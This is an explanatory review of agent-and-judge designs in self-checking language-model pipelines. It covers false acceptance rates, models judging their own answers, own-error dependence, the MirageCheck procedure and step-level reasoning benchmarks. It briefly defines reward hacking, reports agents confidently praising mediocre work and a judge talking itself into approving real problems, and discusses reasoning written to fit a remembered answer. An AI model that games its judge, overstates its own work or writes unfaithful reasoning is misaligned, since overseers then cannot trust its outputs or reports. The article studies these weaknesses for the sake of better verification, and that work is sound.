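# Separating the agent from the judge in self-checking language-model pipelines

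## What are the agent and the judge, and what can pass between them?

A language model is a program that continues the text it receives, and a model call is one request to it together with the reply. Many AI systems now chain these calls so that one does a piece of work and another checks it, in the hope that checking work is easier than producing it. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes developers using such checks to compare models, sort machine-written training data and supply the rewards for training new models.

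The simplest version takes about a page of code. In Anthropic's worked example *Evaluator optimizer* (2024), one model call writes a program and another reviews it. The task is to build a stack, a pile of items with three operations: push adds an item, pop removes the item added last, and getMin returns the smallest item. Each operation must take the same time however tall the pile grows. In the published run, the first call wrote a program that met this requirement by keeping a second pile of minimum values. The second call received the task, the program and an instruction to assess correctness, speed and style. It could return PASS or ask for changes. It found the core algorithm correct but asked for changes because popping an empty stack did nothing instead of raising an error, and because the code lacked documentation. The first call then received its earlier attempt with these comments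 and wrote a new version. The loop runs until the second call returns PASS, with no limit on the number of rounds.

The **agent** is the model, with any tools it uses, that produces the work. The **judge** is the model that decides whether the work is acceptable. Engineers also call it a verifier, evaluator or grader, though Anthropic's engineering guidance on testing agents uses "grader" for any logic that scores an agent, including ordinary test scripts. The work being judged, here the stack program, is the **candidate**. You et al. write the judge as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the candidate, C is everything else the judge receives and ŷ is the verdict. Much of designing a judge is deciding what to include in C.

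One thing that might go there is the agent's **chain of thought**, the written reasoning a model produces before or alongside its answer. The agent in the stack example replies in two fields, one for thoughts and one for code, and the program forwards only the code to the judge. An agent with tools also leaves an **execution trace**: the record of its plan, its tool calls and their reported results. Had the agent run its stack on a few inputs, the trace would hold the commands and whatever output came back. (Anthropic's guidance applies the word "trace" to a fuller record that takes in the reasoning as well.)

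The people who set the task supply other material. A **reference answer** is a solution they accept as correct, such as a working stack from a textbook, and the judge compares candidates with it. A **rubric** is a written list of criteria that the judge uses for scoring. Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the manual for a commercial version of the loop, recommends criteria as concrete as "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values", because vague ones produce noisy scores. Either document is **privileged information** if the judge has it and the agent does not. The term covers anything that helps the judge and that the designer withholds from the agent, including hidden tests for the stack.

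A judge has a **fresh context** when it runs as a new model call that does not contain the agent's earlier conversation or reasoning. The stack judge has a fresh context, but it may use the same model as the agent, since both calls go through the same function.

### What the verdict is for

A programmer who generates ten stacks and keeps those that pass is using the verdict as a filter. Each mistake by the judge affects only one program, either by keeping a bad one or by discarding a good one. However, *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models for mathematics, shows that the more attempts a model needs before one passes, the more likely the passing answer is to be wrong. A long run of failures suggests that the model cannot solve the problem, and every further attempt gives the judge another chance to pass a wrong answer.

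In the stack example, the verdict guides revision, so an error in it also affects what the agent does next. Nowicki and Bhat (2026) write in *Outcomes*, a guide to Anthropic's commercial loop, that a judge that is too strict leads to an extra round, while one that is too lenient ends the loop with the bad version still in place. This understates the harm from a strict judge a little. If the judge wrongly reports that getMin is broken, the agent may rewrite a working function and break it, so the next round starts from worse code.

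Errors do the most harm when the verdict is a training reward. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce outputs like those that received a high reward, so a mistaken pass alters the agent and can affect every program it writes afterwards. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines test suites used as rewards for code-writing models and points out that a gap in a suite accepts the same faulty code on every attempt. The error therefore never averages out, and becomes "a standing reward for a specific wrong program". An agent that learns to collect such rewards is **reward hacking**, which means raising the score a judge or test gives without doing the task better.

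### Six things the two roles can share

The first is the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. When one model fills both roles, the agent and judge share all of them. *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (2026) does this with a model that fills in masked text block by block. The judge uses the agent's frozen weights plus a small set of trained ones, about 1% as many. When the judge's score for a block falls below a threshold, the system writes four alternatives and keeps the best-scoring version.

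An agent and a judge can share weights without sharing conversation context. A user who types "now check your work" into the same chat gives the judge the whole history of the job, including the false starts and the agent's reasons for its choices. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) has the same model review the work in a new session, without access to the conversation that produced it.

The agent and the judge can also share evidence about the work. Suppose the agent reports that its stack passed every test, and the judge reads the report and approves. Both depend on one observation, so if the agent ran the wrong file, both are wrong. A judge that runs the stack itself has its own evidence. You et al. reserve the name "Agent-as-a-Judge" for evaluators that carry out explicit checks like this and base their verdict on the results, rather than scoring only the material they are given.

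The agent and the judge share criteria when both their prompts contain the same list. In the stack example, the judge's prompt gives speed, style and best practice as grounds for assessment, while the agent's prompt contains only the task. Pasting the judge's list into the agent's prompt would make the criteria shared without changing the model, the context or the evidence.

The judge's feedback can reveal its criteria to the agent. For example, the task didn't specify what should happen when someone pops an empty stack, but the judge's comments did, and the second version of the program raised an error in that case. Ordinary, useful comments can reveal, piece by piece, a list of criteria that the designer initially withheld from the agent.

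The last thing that can pass from the judge to the agent is a training signal. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) has a model check its own solutions in three stages. The model first tries to infer the question from the answer and compares it with the original, then looks for factual and logical errors, and finally checks whether the answer is complete. Only solutions that pass every repetition of every stage are used to train the model further. This signal stays in the model's weights, unlike feedback in a conversation, which is lost when the conversation ends.

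A designer can cut any of the six and call the result separation. Nowicki and Bhat's loop produces a research brief on the economics of electric-car charging. Its judge has the same model and tools as the agent, but a fresh context and different criteria. The agent received a list of topics, including "Named-operator economics". The judge's rubric also required a profit or loss figure from a charging company's annual or quarterly report, with a citation to the regulatory filing itself. The agent first cited a news article and then a press release that the company had filed with the regulator. The judge rejected both, and passed the brief on its third reading.

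Anthropic has also described a system for building whole applications, in an engineering post that presents the judge as separate from the agent. In the design experiments, the agent and the judge had the same four criteria in their prompts. In the coding version, they negotiated what "done" would mean for each stage before the agent wrote any code. The judge's advantage was its evidence, which it gathered by clicking through the running application as a user would. A finding about the first judge, which held a standard the agent had not seen, may not hold for this one, which had agreed its standard with the agent beforehand.

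Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, distinguishes four kinds of independence: a reviewer may lack the agent's conversation, lack any memory of earlier reviews, stand outside the agent's chain of command, or be a different model. Any of these can be combined with withholding the original request from the reviewer. The scheme does not cover feedback or training. Some experimental comparisons still change two things at once. Song's fresh-session reviewer had neither the conversation nor the original request, so a difference between it and a same-session reviewer could come from the absence of either. The first version of the paper mislabelled which reviewers had seen the request, and Song later corrected it.

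### Two ways for a verdict to be wrong

A **false acceptance** occurs when the judge passes a wrong candidate, and its rate is the share of wrong candidates that pass. A **false rejection** occurs when the judge fails a right candidate, and its rate is the share of right candidates that fail. Statisticians call these errors false positives and false negatives. The person who receives the accepted work usually wants to know the share of accepted candidates that are wrong, which has a different denominator from the false acceptance rate.

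In this illustrative example, 60 of 100 candidate stacks are right, and the judge accepts 95% of the right ones. The table compares two rates of false acceptance.

| | Judge accepts 70% of wrong candidates | Judge accepts 10% of wrong candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Right candidates accepted (of 60) | 57 | 57 |
| Wrong candidates accepted (of 40) | 28 | 4 |
| Total accepted | 85 | 61 |
| Share of accepted candidates that are wrong | 33% | about 7% |

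With no judge, 40% of the stacks would be wrong. The lenient judge reduces that only to 33%, even though it almost never rejects correct programs and would look good to anyone who watched it judge them. Its pass rate of 85% also overstates the share of stacks that are correct, which is 60%. Someone who knows how often the judge passes correct stacks and how often it passes incorrect ones can correct this error.

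The stricter judge might not slow the loop much. If every revision were a new draw from the same pool, which real revisions are not, the loop would take 1.2 rounds on average with the lenient judge and 1.6 with the stricter one.

How likely an accepted candidate is to be right depends on the candidates as well as on the judge. If the stricter judge is given a harder task, on which only 5 candidates in 100 are right, about two thirds of what it accepts will be wrong. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect on two sets of programming problems, using each problem's sample tests as the judge. The tests caught 88% of a small model's wrong programs on the first set and 89% on the second, but 64.5% of the programs that passed were wrong on the first set, compared with 24% on the second. The tests never reject a right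 program, so these figures imply that about 6% of the model's programs were right on the first set and about 25% on the second.

Model judges differ considerably in whether they tend to accept wrong answers or reject right ones. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, cite one judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Another, tested on different material, accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. They combine the two rates into J, which is 1 minus the false acceptance rate minus the false rejection rate. If errors fall at random, training on the verdicts has roughly the same effect as multiplying the reward by J. For the judges in the table, J is 0.25 and 0.85.

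Judges seem to accept wrong answers more often than they reject right ones. In *SLMJury* (2026), which compares small models as judges, 60 to 65% of the errors among the three best judges were acceptances of wrong answers, though that share depends partly on how many wrong answers the judges saw. Xu and colleagues also had two small models look for errors in their own solutions to olympiad problems. The models flagged only 12.5% and 8.8% of their wrong answers, a false acceptance rate near 90%, which is well above that of the lenient judge in the table. Larger models may do much better.

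## Why not let a model check its own work, and is a fresh copy of it enough?

The case for letting a model check its own work is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Finding a root of x³ − 2x² − 5x + 6 = 0 takes some algebra or a lucky guess, but anyone given x = 3 can substitute it and get 27 − 18 − 15 + 6 = 0, which confirms that 3 is a root. The check uses different steps from the solution, and its result does not depend on who proposed the 3. A model that does the algebra badly may still get the arithmetic right. If all work were like this, one model could do and check the work without much risk.

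A lot of work has no such step. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verification Mirage* that this is true of questions about medical images. Suppose a model looks at a chest X-ray and answers that the fluid is on the left. To check this, a judge has to find the fluid and decide which side it is on, which means answering the original question again. A model that misread the image may well misread it the same way again.

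### When checking is easier than producing

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes computational, factual and aesthetic versions of the gap between producing and checking. The equation is a computational case. Computer scientists widely believe that many such problems are harder to solve than to check, although the general claim, P ≠ NP, remains unproved. With facts, the gap is between recall and recognition. Someone who cannot name the capital of Australia may still recognise Canberra as the answer. In aesthetic work, a reader can recognise good prose without being able to write it, but there is no agreed right answer to compare the reader's verdict with.

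To study the factual case, Davidson and colleagues invented 25 facts in each of six subject areas, such as the cure for a disease that does not exist, and trained eight open models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters on ten paraphrases of each fact. After every pass through the data, they asked the models to state the facts and to judge statements of them. The models learned to judge first. For a stretch of training, a model could tell the right cure from a wrong one well above chance but almost never named it. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to state the invented ones collapsed, while the ability to judge them declined more slowly.

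This advantage has limits. The researchers changed the answers to some facts and trained the models on the new versions. The models gave the new answers, but when asked to judge, they accepted both the old and new ones, so a judge like this would pass work that is out of date. Recognition also doesn't help where the training data contain too little information. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash went through the same stages on stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, and where there was little public record, they could neither recall the right figure nor recognise it.

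A check is also harder when the wrong answers are plausible. Davidson and colleagues point out that "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London". A model that checks its own work has only plausible wrong answers to reject, because it produced each one by rating it more plausible than the right answer.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, measured how well Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, judges its own answers. The model answered 75.5% of about 7,200 trivia questions correctly. When shown each answer and asked whether it was right, the model endorsed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Keeping only the endorsed answers would reduce the share of wrong ones from 24.5% to about 18%. The model was better at judging answers that the researchers had substituted for its own. On a scale where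 0 means that the verdicts do not separate right from wrong, it scored 1.67 on its own answers, 2.57 on plausible substitutes and 5.08 on unrelated ones. Authorship is not the only difference between these cases, since a model's own errors fall by definition on questions that it finds hard.

Gemma caught some of its own errors, which is a little surprising because the researchers had set it to write the most probable continuation at each step, so by that measure it had already given its best answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that the model's internal activations contained a partly separate assessment. They trained a simple classifier on the activations at the line break after each answer, which the later request to check could not influence. The classifier scored 0.958 at predicting which wrong answers the model would flag, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best prediction from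 the model's outward behaviour, including its stated confidence, scored 0.715. So, at least for facts, checking an answer with the same weights does more than repeat the process that produced it.

But a model that notices an error may still not find the right answer. When the researchers asked Gemma to try again, it changed 97% of the wrong answers it had flagged but only 27% of the wrong ones it had endorsed. About 28 to 40% of the changes produced a right answer, and overall accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

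That result is slightly more encouraging than the one that shaped early opinion. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models rarely improved their reasoning when asked to review it without outside feedback, and sometimes made it worse. They studied chains of reasoning in the models of the time, while Gemma's gain concerns single facts. The paper's main lesson for designers was to give the model some outside feedback, which many agents now receive.

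### Agents that run their own tests

An agent that works at a command line can run its program and see what happens. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, examined how well ten such agents check their work this way. Each agent attempted the 89 tasks of a benchmark called TerminalBench2.1 three times. The researchers could not tell from the final scores alone whether an agent's checks had been right, because the agent might have changed its work afterwards. They therefore had three models, one of which was also among the ten studied, read each execution trace and mark the point at which the agent first had a complete solution. They then replayed the agent's commands up to that point on a clean machine and ran the benchmark's official test on the result to find out whether the solution was right when the agent checked it.

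In one task, the agent must fill in the missing steps of a proof that n + m = m + n, written for Coq, a program that checks proofs mechanically. GLM-5.2, one of the ten models, filled the gaps and compiled the file, but Coq rejected a step in which the agent had applied an equation in the wrong direction. The agent replaced the step, compiled again and stopped once the proof passed. This check is as good as substituting a root back into its equation, because Coq's verdict doesn't depend on the agent's judgment.

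Across all the tasks, the agents checked their first complete solution in 99.5% of cases without being told to. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time. But the checks failed to expose 38.6% of the wrong solutions, including a few where the check produced no result. Only about half of the solutions that passed the agents' own checks were right. After detecting an error, an agent ended with a correct solution 49.4% of the time.

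| Agent | First solution right | Wrong first solutions detected | Detected errors repaired | Final solution right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 75.5% | 78.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 71.2% | 77.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.8% | 53.8% | 75.7% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21.3% | 66.0% | 32.7% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| Average of all ten | 31.9% | 61.4% | 49.4% | 57.3% |

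Self-checking clearly helped in these runs. Average accuracy rose by 25 percentage points between the first complete solution and the last. Surprisingly, the third column shows that the stronger agents detected a smaller share of their errors than the weaker ones did. Their mistakes may be subtler, since a model that no longer writes programs that crash has fewer easy errors to find. The figures do not compare the agents as judges of the same work, but they do suggest that improving an agent will not by itself reduce the share of its errors that it misses.

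One likely reason an agent can miss four errors in ten, even with a real machine to test on, is that it chooses its own tests. If it has misread a requirement, its tests will share the misreading, and the wrong program will actually pass them. Luo and colleagues cite other research in which agents' own tests provided weak evidence and failed to separate correct programs from realistic faulty ones.

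The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because they depend on where the annotating models placed the first complete solution. On 20 traces checked by hand, the three annotators got between 77% and 87% of the labels fully right. All ten agents also ran inside the same simple software, which may affect how often they check.

### A separate evaluator at Anthropic

Anthropic's March 2026 post on building whole applications describes a related weakness. When agents were asked to evaluate their own work, they confidently praised it even when a person could see that it was mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test can determine whether the work is good. To address this, the engineer who wrote the post had a separate agent do the judging.

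In the design experiments, the judge opened the live web page, took screenshots, scored the page on the four criteria it shared with the agent, and wrote a critique. The agent then either refined its design or started again. A run had 5 to 15 rounds and took up to four hours. In a run for a Dutch art museum, the agent had produced a polished but conventional dark page by the ninth round. In the tenth, it discarded that design and built a three-dimensional gallery in which visitors move between rooms through doorways. Scores generally rose over the rounds, though the engineer sometimes preferred a version from the middle of a run to the final one.

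The first version of each page, produced before the judge gave any feedback, was already noticeably better than what the model produced without the criteria, so part of the improvement came from telling the agent what good design meant. A phrase in the criteria about museum quality also pushed the pages towards one particular look.

For whole applications, the engineer added a planner that expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. The agent then built one feature at a time. Before each stage, the agent proposed a contract, the judge reviewed it, and the two negotiated. These contracts could be detailed; the one for a game's level editor had 27 criteria. If the finished stage scored below a threshold on any of the judge's grading criteria, the work went back to the agent.

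The engineer compared this system with a single agent by asking each for a program that makes retro video games. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but the characters in the game did not respond to the controls. The full system's program had some flaws, including a wall too high to jump over, but the engineer could play the game. The full system cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent.

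Separating the roles did not make the judge strict. In early runs it found real problems, then reasoned that they were minor and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. The engineer read its logs for verdicts that a person would have disputed and rewrote its prompt, repeating this several times before the verdicts seemed reasonable. Some bugs in deeply nested features still got through. The post therefore claims only that it is much easier to make a separate judge sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own work. The engineer's corrections made the judge sceptical by giving it a standard that neither model call had supplied.

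The judge's value also changed with the model. The first version of the system ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and many of its tasks were at the limit of what that model could do alone. With Opus 4.6, the engineer stopped dividing the work into stages and moved the judge to the end of the build. On tasks that the newer model handled reliably by itself, the judge had become "unnecessary overhead", but it still helped with harder parts. When the new system built a music program, which cost about $124 and took four hours, the judge found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and, later, that the record button did not record anything.

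This evidence comes from a developer's account, without a controlled trial. The comparison on the game program changed the planner, the contracts, the judge and the budget at once, and one person assessed a single run of each setup. The results are a good reason to try a separate judge, but they cannot show how much of the improvement came from separation.

### A fresh context with the same weights

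Jin and colleagues tested judges that shared the agent's weights but not its conversation. They had six open-weight models, each able to process images as well as text and small enough to run on one good graphics card, answer questions about five sets of medical images. Then, in a fresh context, they showed the same model the image, the question and the proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct or incorrect. They did not tell the judge who had written the answer.

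The judges accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers on average (72.9% when averaged by dataset). The rate ranged from 46% for Phi-4-Multimodal to 92% for HuatuoGPT-Vision. The judges' accuracy was about 56% when right and wrong answers were weighted equally, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A fresh context was therefore far from enough for these models. The experiment does not show whether it was any better than the old context, because every judge had a fresh one.

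To test whether the judges were simply deferring to the answer they were shown, Jin and colleagues hid that answer and had the model solve the problem again. In 79.0% of the cases where the first answer had been wrong, the second answer repeated the error or was compatible with it. Under stricter scoring, only 8.3% of the new answers were right. Hiding the first answer prevents the model from deferring to it, but the model's reading of the image stays much the same. A judge that compared the two answers accepted between 83% and 95% of wrong answers, depending on the dataset.

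Another possible explanation is that the judges made little use of the image. The researchers swapped each image for the most similar one they could find in the same dataset. The judges still accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 70% of the right ones. Their verdicts therefore depended on the image to some degree, but not in a way that separated right answers from wrong. This result is hard to interpret on its own because a similar image may show the same condition. A test of Phi-4-Multimodal gave clearer evidence. The researchers took 68 yes-or-no questions where the model had accepted one answer and asked it to judge the opposite answer. It accepted both answers for 63 of the questions.

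Errors of this kind persisted when the verdicts guided revision. In a five-round loop, the models received the judge's verdict and explanation, then answered again. Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of the answers that began wrong were still wrong at the end and had the judge's approval. Only 1.5% to 5.9% ended right. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% before the loop to 38.6% after it. The prompt for each new attempt asked for a "corrected answer" even after a favourable verdict, which may have led the models to change correct answers.

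These are small models answering difficult questions. In a comparison of five of them on sampled questions, false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points lower on everyday images than on medical ones. It would be unreasonable to expect a frontier model checking a spreadsheet to pass 71% of its errors. The command-line agents, which had real feedback and several of which were much larger, missed 38.6%.

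### Would a different model be a better judge?

A judge that accepts most wrong answers may just be lenient with every model. To test this, Jin and colleagues had all six judges grade every wrong answer from all six models without telling them which model wrote it, producing 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 wrong answers. Their statistical analysis adjusted for some judges being more lenient than others and some models' mistakes being easier for any judge to accept. All six judges still accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors, a tendency called **own-error dependence**.

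The researchers report it as an odds ratio, which ranged from 2.32 for a medical model called Lingshu to 8.53 for Google's MedGemma. An odds ratio multiplies the odds of acceptance, not the number of acceptances. Suppose a judge accepts 40 of every 100 wrong answers from other models, which gives odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 2.32 gives odds of 1.55, so the judge accepts about 61 of every 100 of its own wrong answers. Multiplying by 8.53 gives odds of 5.69, or about 85 in 100.

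So replacing the judge with a different model should help, and a smaller experiment in the same paper allows a rough estimate of how much. On 1,200 answers, half of them right, the judges accepted their own wrong answers about 18 percentage points more often than they accepted other models' wrong answers. Subtracting this from the overall figure of 71% suggests that they still accepted about half of other models' mistakes. The two numbers come from different samples, so the estimate could be fairly inaccurate.

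A judge may pass another model's mistake because it is lenient in general, or because it makes the same mistake itself, since different developers train on much of the same material. We can't determine which from acceptance rates alone. Some of the six models are also related. MedGemma, for example, is a medical model related to Gemma, which was also in the test. A judge with less in common with the agent might do better than this estimate implies. Even so, a different model name is weak evidence of different errors.

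Own-error dependence is close to self-preference, the tendency of models acting as judges to prefer their own outputs, which several studies had already found in 2024. Self-preference is hard to interpret because a model's answers might really be better than the alternatives. The smaller experiment deals with this by comparing right answers only with right answers, and wrong with wrong. The judges favoured their own work by about 10 percentage points when the answers were right and about 18 when they were wrong. Real quality cannot explain the second figure, because every answer in that group was wrong.

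It is less certain whether the bias towards their own errors is more than ordinary self-preference. Jin and colleagues put the average difference between the two figures at 7.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.2 to 12.0. Much of this comes from Gemma-4, where the difference was 26 points. The other five models average about 3.3 points, and two of them showed a slight difference in the opposite direction. The distinction may not matter to a designer, since wrong answers get through either way. But the 10 points on right answers do matter in practice, because a judge from another model would lack that leniency too and would reject more of the agent's correct work.

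The experiment does not show what causes own-error dependence. The judge may have the same blind spots as the agent, or it may respond to a familiar style of answer. If style is the cause, rewriting the answer in neutral words might help. If blind spots are the cause, the judge needs to approach the problem in a way that does not lead to the same mistake.

### Giving the judge something specific to look for

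Jin and colleagues based their procedure, MirageCheck, on the second possibility. It uses the same model throughout and applies only to answers that the judge has already accepted, for example, one that places the fluid in the left lung.

1. **Contrast.** The model answers the question again in a fresh context, without seeing the first answer. Say that it now places the fluid on the right. Another call, which sees both answers but not the image, turns the disagreement into a neutral question such as "Which side of the chest is cloudier at the base?"
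2. **Measure.** A fresh call sees the image and the neutral question but neither of the answers. It writes down what it observes.
3. **Bind.** A last call sees the observation and the two answers in random order, without knowing which was the original. It picks the one that the observation supports. If that is not the original answer, the system withdraws its acceptance.

The second answer is used only to decide what to look for and never counts as a vote. The observation determines the result. The procedure is meant to create a substitution step for problems that lack one.

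The procedure helped only partly. Average false acceptance fell from 72.9% to 39.5%, and the score that weighs right and wrong answers equally rose from 55.5% to 61.2%, though it did not improve on one of the five datasets. The judge also rejected more right answers. On a dataset where the paper gives both rates, false acceptance fell from 72.5% to 40.3% while false rejection rose from 14.8% to 31.4%. The procedure stopped the five-round loop from doing harm but did not make it improve answers, and accuracy ended at 41.3%, almost exactly where it had started.

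MirageCheck needed about nine model calls per answer on the datasets where the researchers counted them, so the extra computation might have explained the gain. To test this, they asked the ordinary judge nine times and took the majority verdict. On the answers where every method returned a verdict, the majority vote still accepted 76% of the wrong ones, compared with 56% for MirageCheck. Repeating the question helps when errors are random, but most of the judge's errors were not random.

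Showing the judges where to look was not enough either. For some images, the researchers had a reliable outline of the relevant region. Marking it on the image made the judges reject more answers, both right and wrong, without clearly improving their ability to tell them apart. Another small test used questions about whether a region lay to the left or right of the middle, or above or below it. Giving the judges the coordinate that settled the question raised the share of correct verdicts from 48% to 57%, while a true but irrelevant coordinate produced no such gain. Even with the information they needed, the judges still got 43% of verdicts wrong, which shows that much of the weakness lay in the judges themselves.

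### Training a model to check itself

The models discussed so far had no special training in judging their own work. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of each of three small Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems and another copy only to judge whether its own solutions were right. To determine which verdicts to reward, they used a simple program that compared each solution with a reference answer. They gave the judging copies equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, because a model that fails most problems could otherwise score well by rejecting everything.

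They then tested all the models as judges of solutions written by a different model.

| Model size | Accuracy as a judge before training | After training to solve | After training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion parameters | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training the two smaller models to solve problems did little for their judging or even harmed it, while training them to judge helped a good deal. Chen and colleagues conclude that better solving does not bring better checking, but their largest model does not fit this well. Training it to solve problems brought its judging score within a point of that of the copy trained to judge. The gap could close further in larger models, which the researchers did not test.

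The models trained only to judge also became better at solving. They scored within about 1.5 points of the solvers on average across six sets of problems, and the largest did so with about a quarter as much text per answer. The smallest model could also use its verdicts to choose among its own attempts. Considering those verdicts as well as which answer was most common raised its score on one set of 500 problems from 55.2% to 56.4%. Before the training, its verdicts had made hardly any difference on that set and had lowered its score on another. These gains are modest, but they show that models check their own work poorly partly because nobody had taught them how.

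Luo and colleagues reached a similar view with their command-line agents. They let a smaller model work until it had a complete solution, then had GLM-5.2 take over to check and repair it. They trained the smaller model only on GLM-5.2's part of the successful runs. Across three models, this raised the share of tasks solved at the first attempt by 9.7 to 16.9 percentage points. Better checking and repair accounted for only a little over half of this gain, because the first solutions also got better. Training on complete runs by GLM-5.2 helped less, probably because those runs showed the smaller model how to fix GLM-5.2's mistakes rather than its own.

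Neither experiment shows that training removes own-error dependence. Chen and colleagues compared judges on another model's solutions, and Luo and colleagues measured how often wrong solutions became right, which combines detecting errors with repairing them. A model trained this way can check its work alone afterwards, but both experiments also needed something outside the model to establish which of its answers were wrong during training. The mathematics judges learned from reference answers, and the command-line agents learned from a stronger model's successes, which the training tasks' tests had confirmed.

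## How reliably do AI judges find errors in chain-of-thought reasoning?

The judges in the medical-image experiments received an image, a question and a proposed answer, but no reasoning. An agent that writes out its chain of thought gives the judge more to check, and each step of a long argument may be easy to check even when the whole is not. Researchers have tested this mainly on mathematics, where experts can usually agree on which steps are wrong. In most of these tests, the judge receives only the problem and the agent's written reasoning, with no reference answer.

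Suppose someone asks a model what remainder 7¹⁰ leaves when divided by 6, and it writes:

1. 7¹⁰ = (7²)⁸, because 2 + 8 = 10.
2. 7² = 49, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 6.
3. (7²)⁸ therefore leaves the same remainder as 1⁸, which is 1.
4. So 7¹⁰ leaves remainder 1.

The answer is right, but line 1 is wrong. Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so (7²)⁸ is 7¹⁶, and the line should have said (7²)⁵. The mistake doesn't change the answer here because 49 leaves remainder 1, and 1 to any power is 1. If the question had been about division by 5, 49 would leave remainder 4, and the wrong exponent would give a final remainder of 1 (from 4⁸) instead of 4 (from 4⁵). A program that checks only the final answer would therefore approve a method that fails on other questions.

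A judge could do four things with this chain. It could report that there is an error somewhere, or name line 1 as the first wrong step. It could also detect a missing step. If someone corrected the exponent and deleted line 2, every remaining line would be true, but nothing would explain where the 1 in line 3 came from. Finally, the judge could try to determine whether the model really reached its answer through these lines. The model might have used the fact that 7 is one more than 6, so every power of 7 leaves remainder 1, and written the four lines afterwards.

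### Correct steps and faithful steps

Researchers discuss this last question as one of faithfulness, but they use the word in two ways. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) applies it to the logic of the text, where each step should follow from the earlier ones and no essential step should be missing. Many others reserve it for a match between the written steps and the computation that produced the answer. In this second sense, faithfulness is separate from correctness. The faulty chain above is faithful if the model really did add the exponents, while even a correct derivation is unfaithful if the model remembered the answer and wrote the steps to fit.

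A judge cannot tell from the text alone whether a chain is faithful in this way. Two models could write the same correct derivation, one by working through it and the other by recalling the answer first. The judge would receive identical input in both cases, so apart from chance variation it would return the same verdict, which would be wrong for one of them. A more capable judge would do no better, because the text doesn't contain the information needed to distinguish the two cases. The text can sometimes provide evidence against faithfulness, for example when the steps lead to 3 and the answer is 1, but it can't confirm that a sensible-looking chain is what the model used to reach its answer.

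Interfering with the agent gives better evidence. Mittal and Arike describe experiments from 2023 in which Lanham and colleagues cut chains short or corrupted them and checked whether the answer changed. If the model still answers 1 after line 3 is garbled, it probably was not relying on line 3. Also in 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that biasing the input could change a model's answer without changing its stated reasoning. A judge that only reads a finished chain cannot run tests like these. The results that follow, including those for C2-Faith despite its name, therefore concern whether the written steps are correct and complete.

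### The first benchmarks

BIG-Bench Mistake, published in 2023, was an early test of whether models could find errors in chains of thought. According to Mittal and Arike's summary, models struggled to locate the errors but could correct them once told where they were.

In ProcessBench (Zheng et al., 2024), a judge reads a model's solution to a mathematics problem and either names the first wrong step or reports that there is none. The problems range from school exercises to olympiad questions. The score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, 2ab / (a + b), where a is the share of flawed solutions in which the judge names the right step and b is the share of sound solutions that it clears. A judge with 60% on flawed solutions and 90% on sound ones scores 72%, slightly below the ordinary average of 75%. The difference grows as the two accuracies move apart, so a judge that clears every solution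 scores 0, although its ordinary average is 50%.

High scores on ProcessBench turned out to be a poor predictor of performance on harder material. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained specially to score reasoning steps, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on the same task in *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which used newer olympiad problems and stronger agents. Only about a tenth of the ProcessBench problems ask for an argument instead of a single checkable answer. On the rest, a judge that already knows the answer can use it as a shortcut.

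### Judging the work of stronger agents

For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues collected 80 problems from ten recent competitions and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions in numbered steps. They kept 200 solutions, with 1,860 steps in total, and human experts spent more than 500 hours marking the steps right or wrong. The experts counted any step that builds on an earlier mistake as wrong, so line 4 of the remainder example would fail although its claim is true. By this standard, 42% of the steps were wrong.

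The researchers then tested 29 judges. These are some of their harmonic-mean scores from October 2025:

| Judge | Is the whole solution right? | Is each step right? | Which step is the first wrong one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.5 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 83.7 | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.4 | 60.4 | 39.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 33.6 | 24.7 | 21.3 |
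| Llama-3.3-70B | 28.2 | 18.4 | 2.5 |

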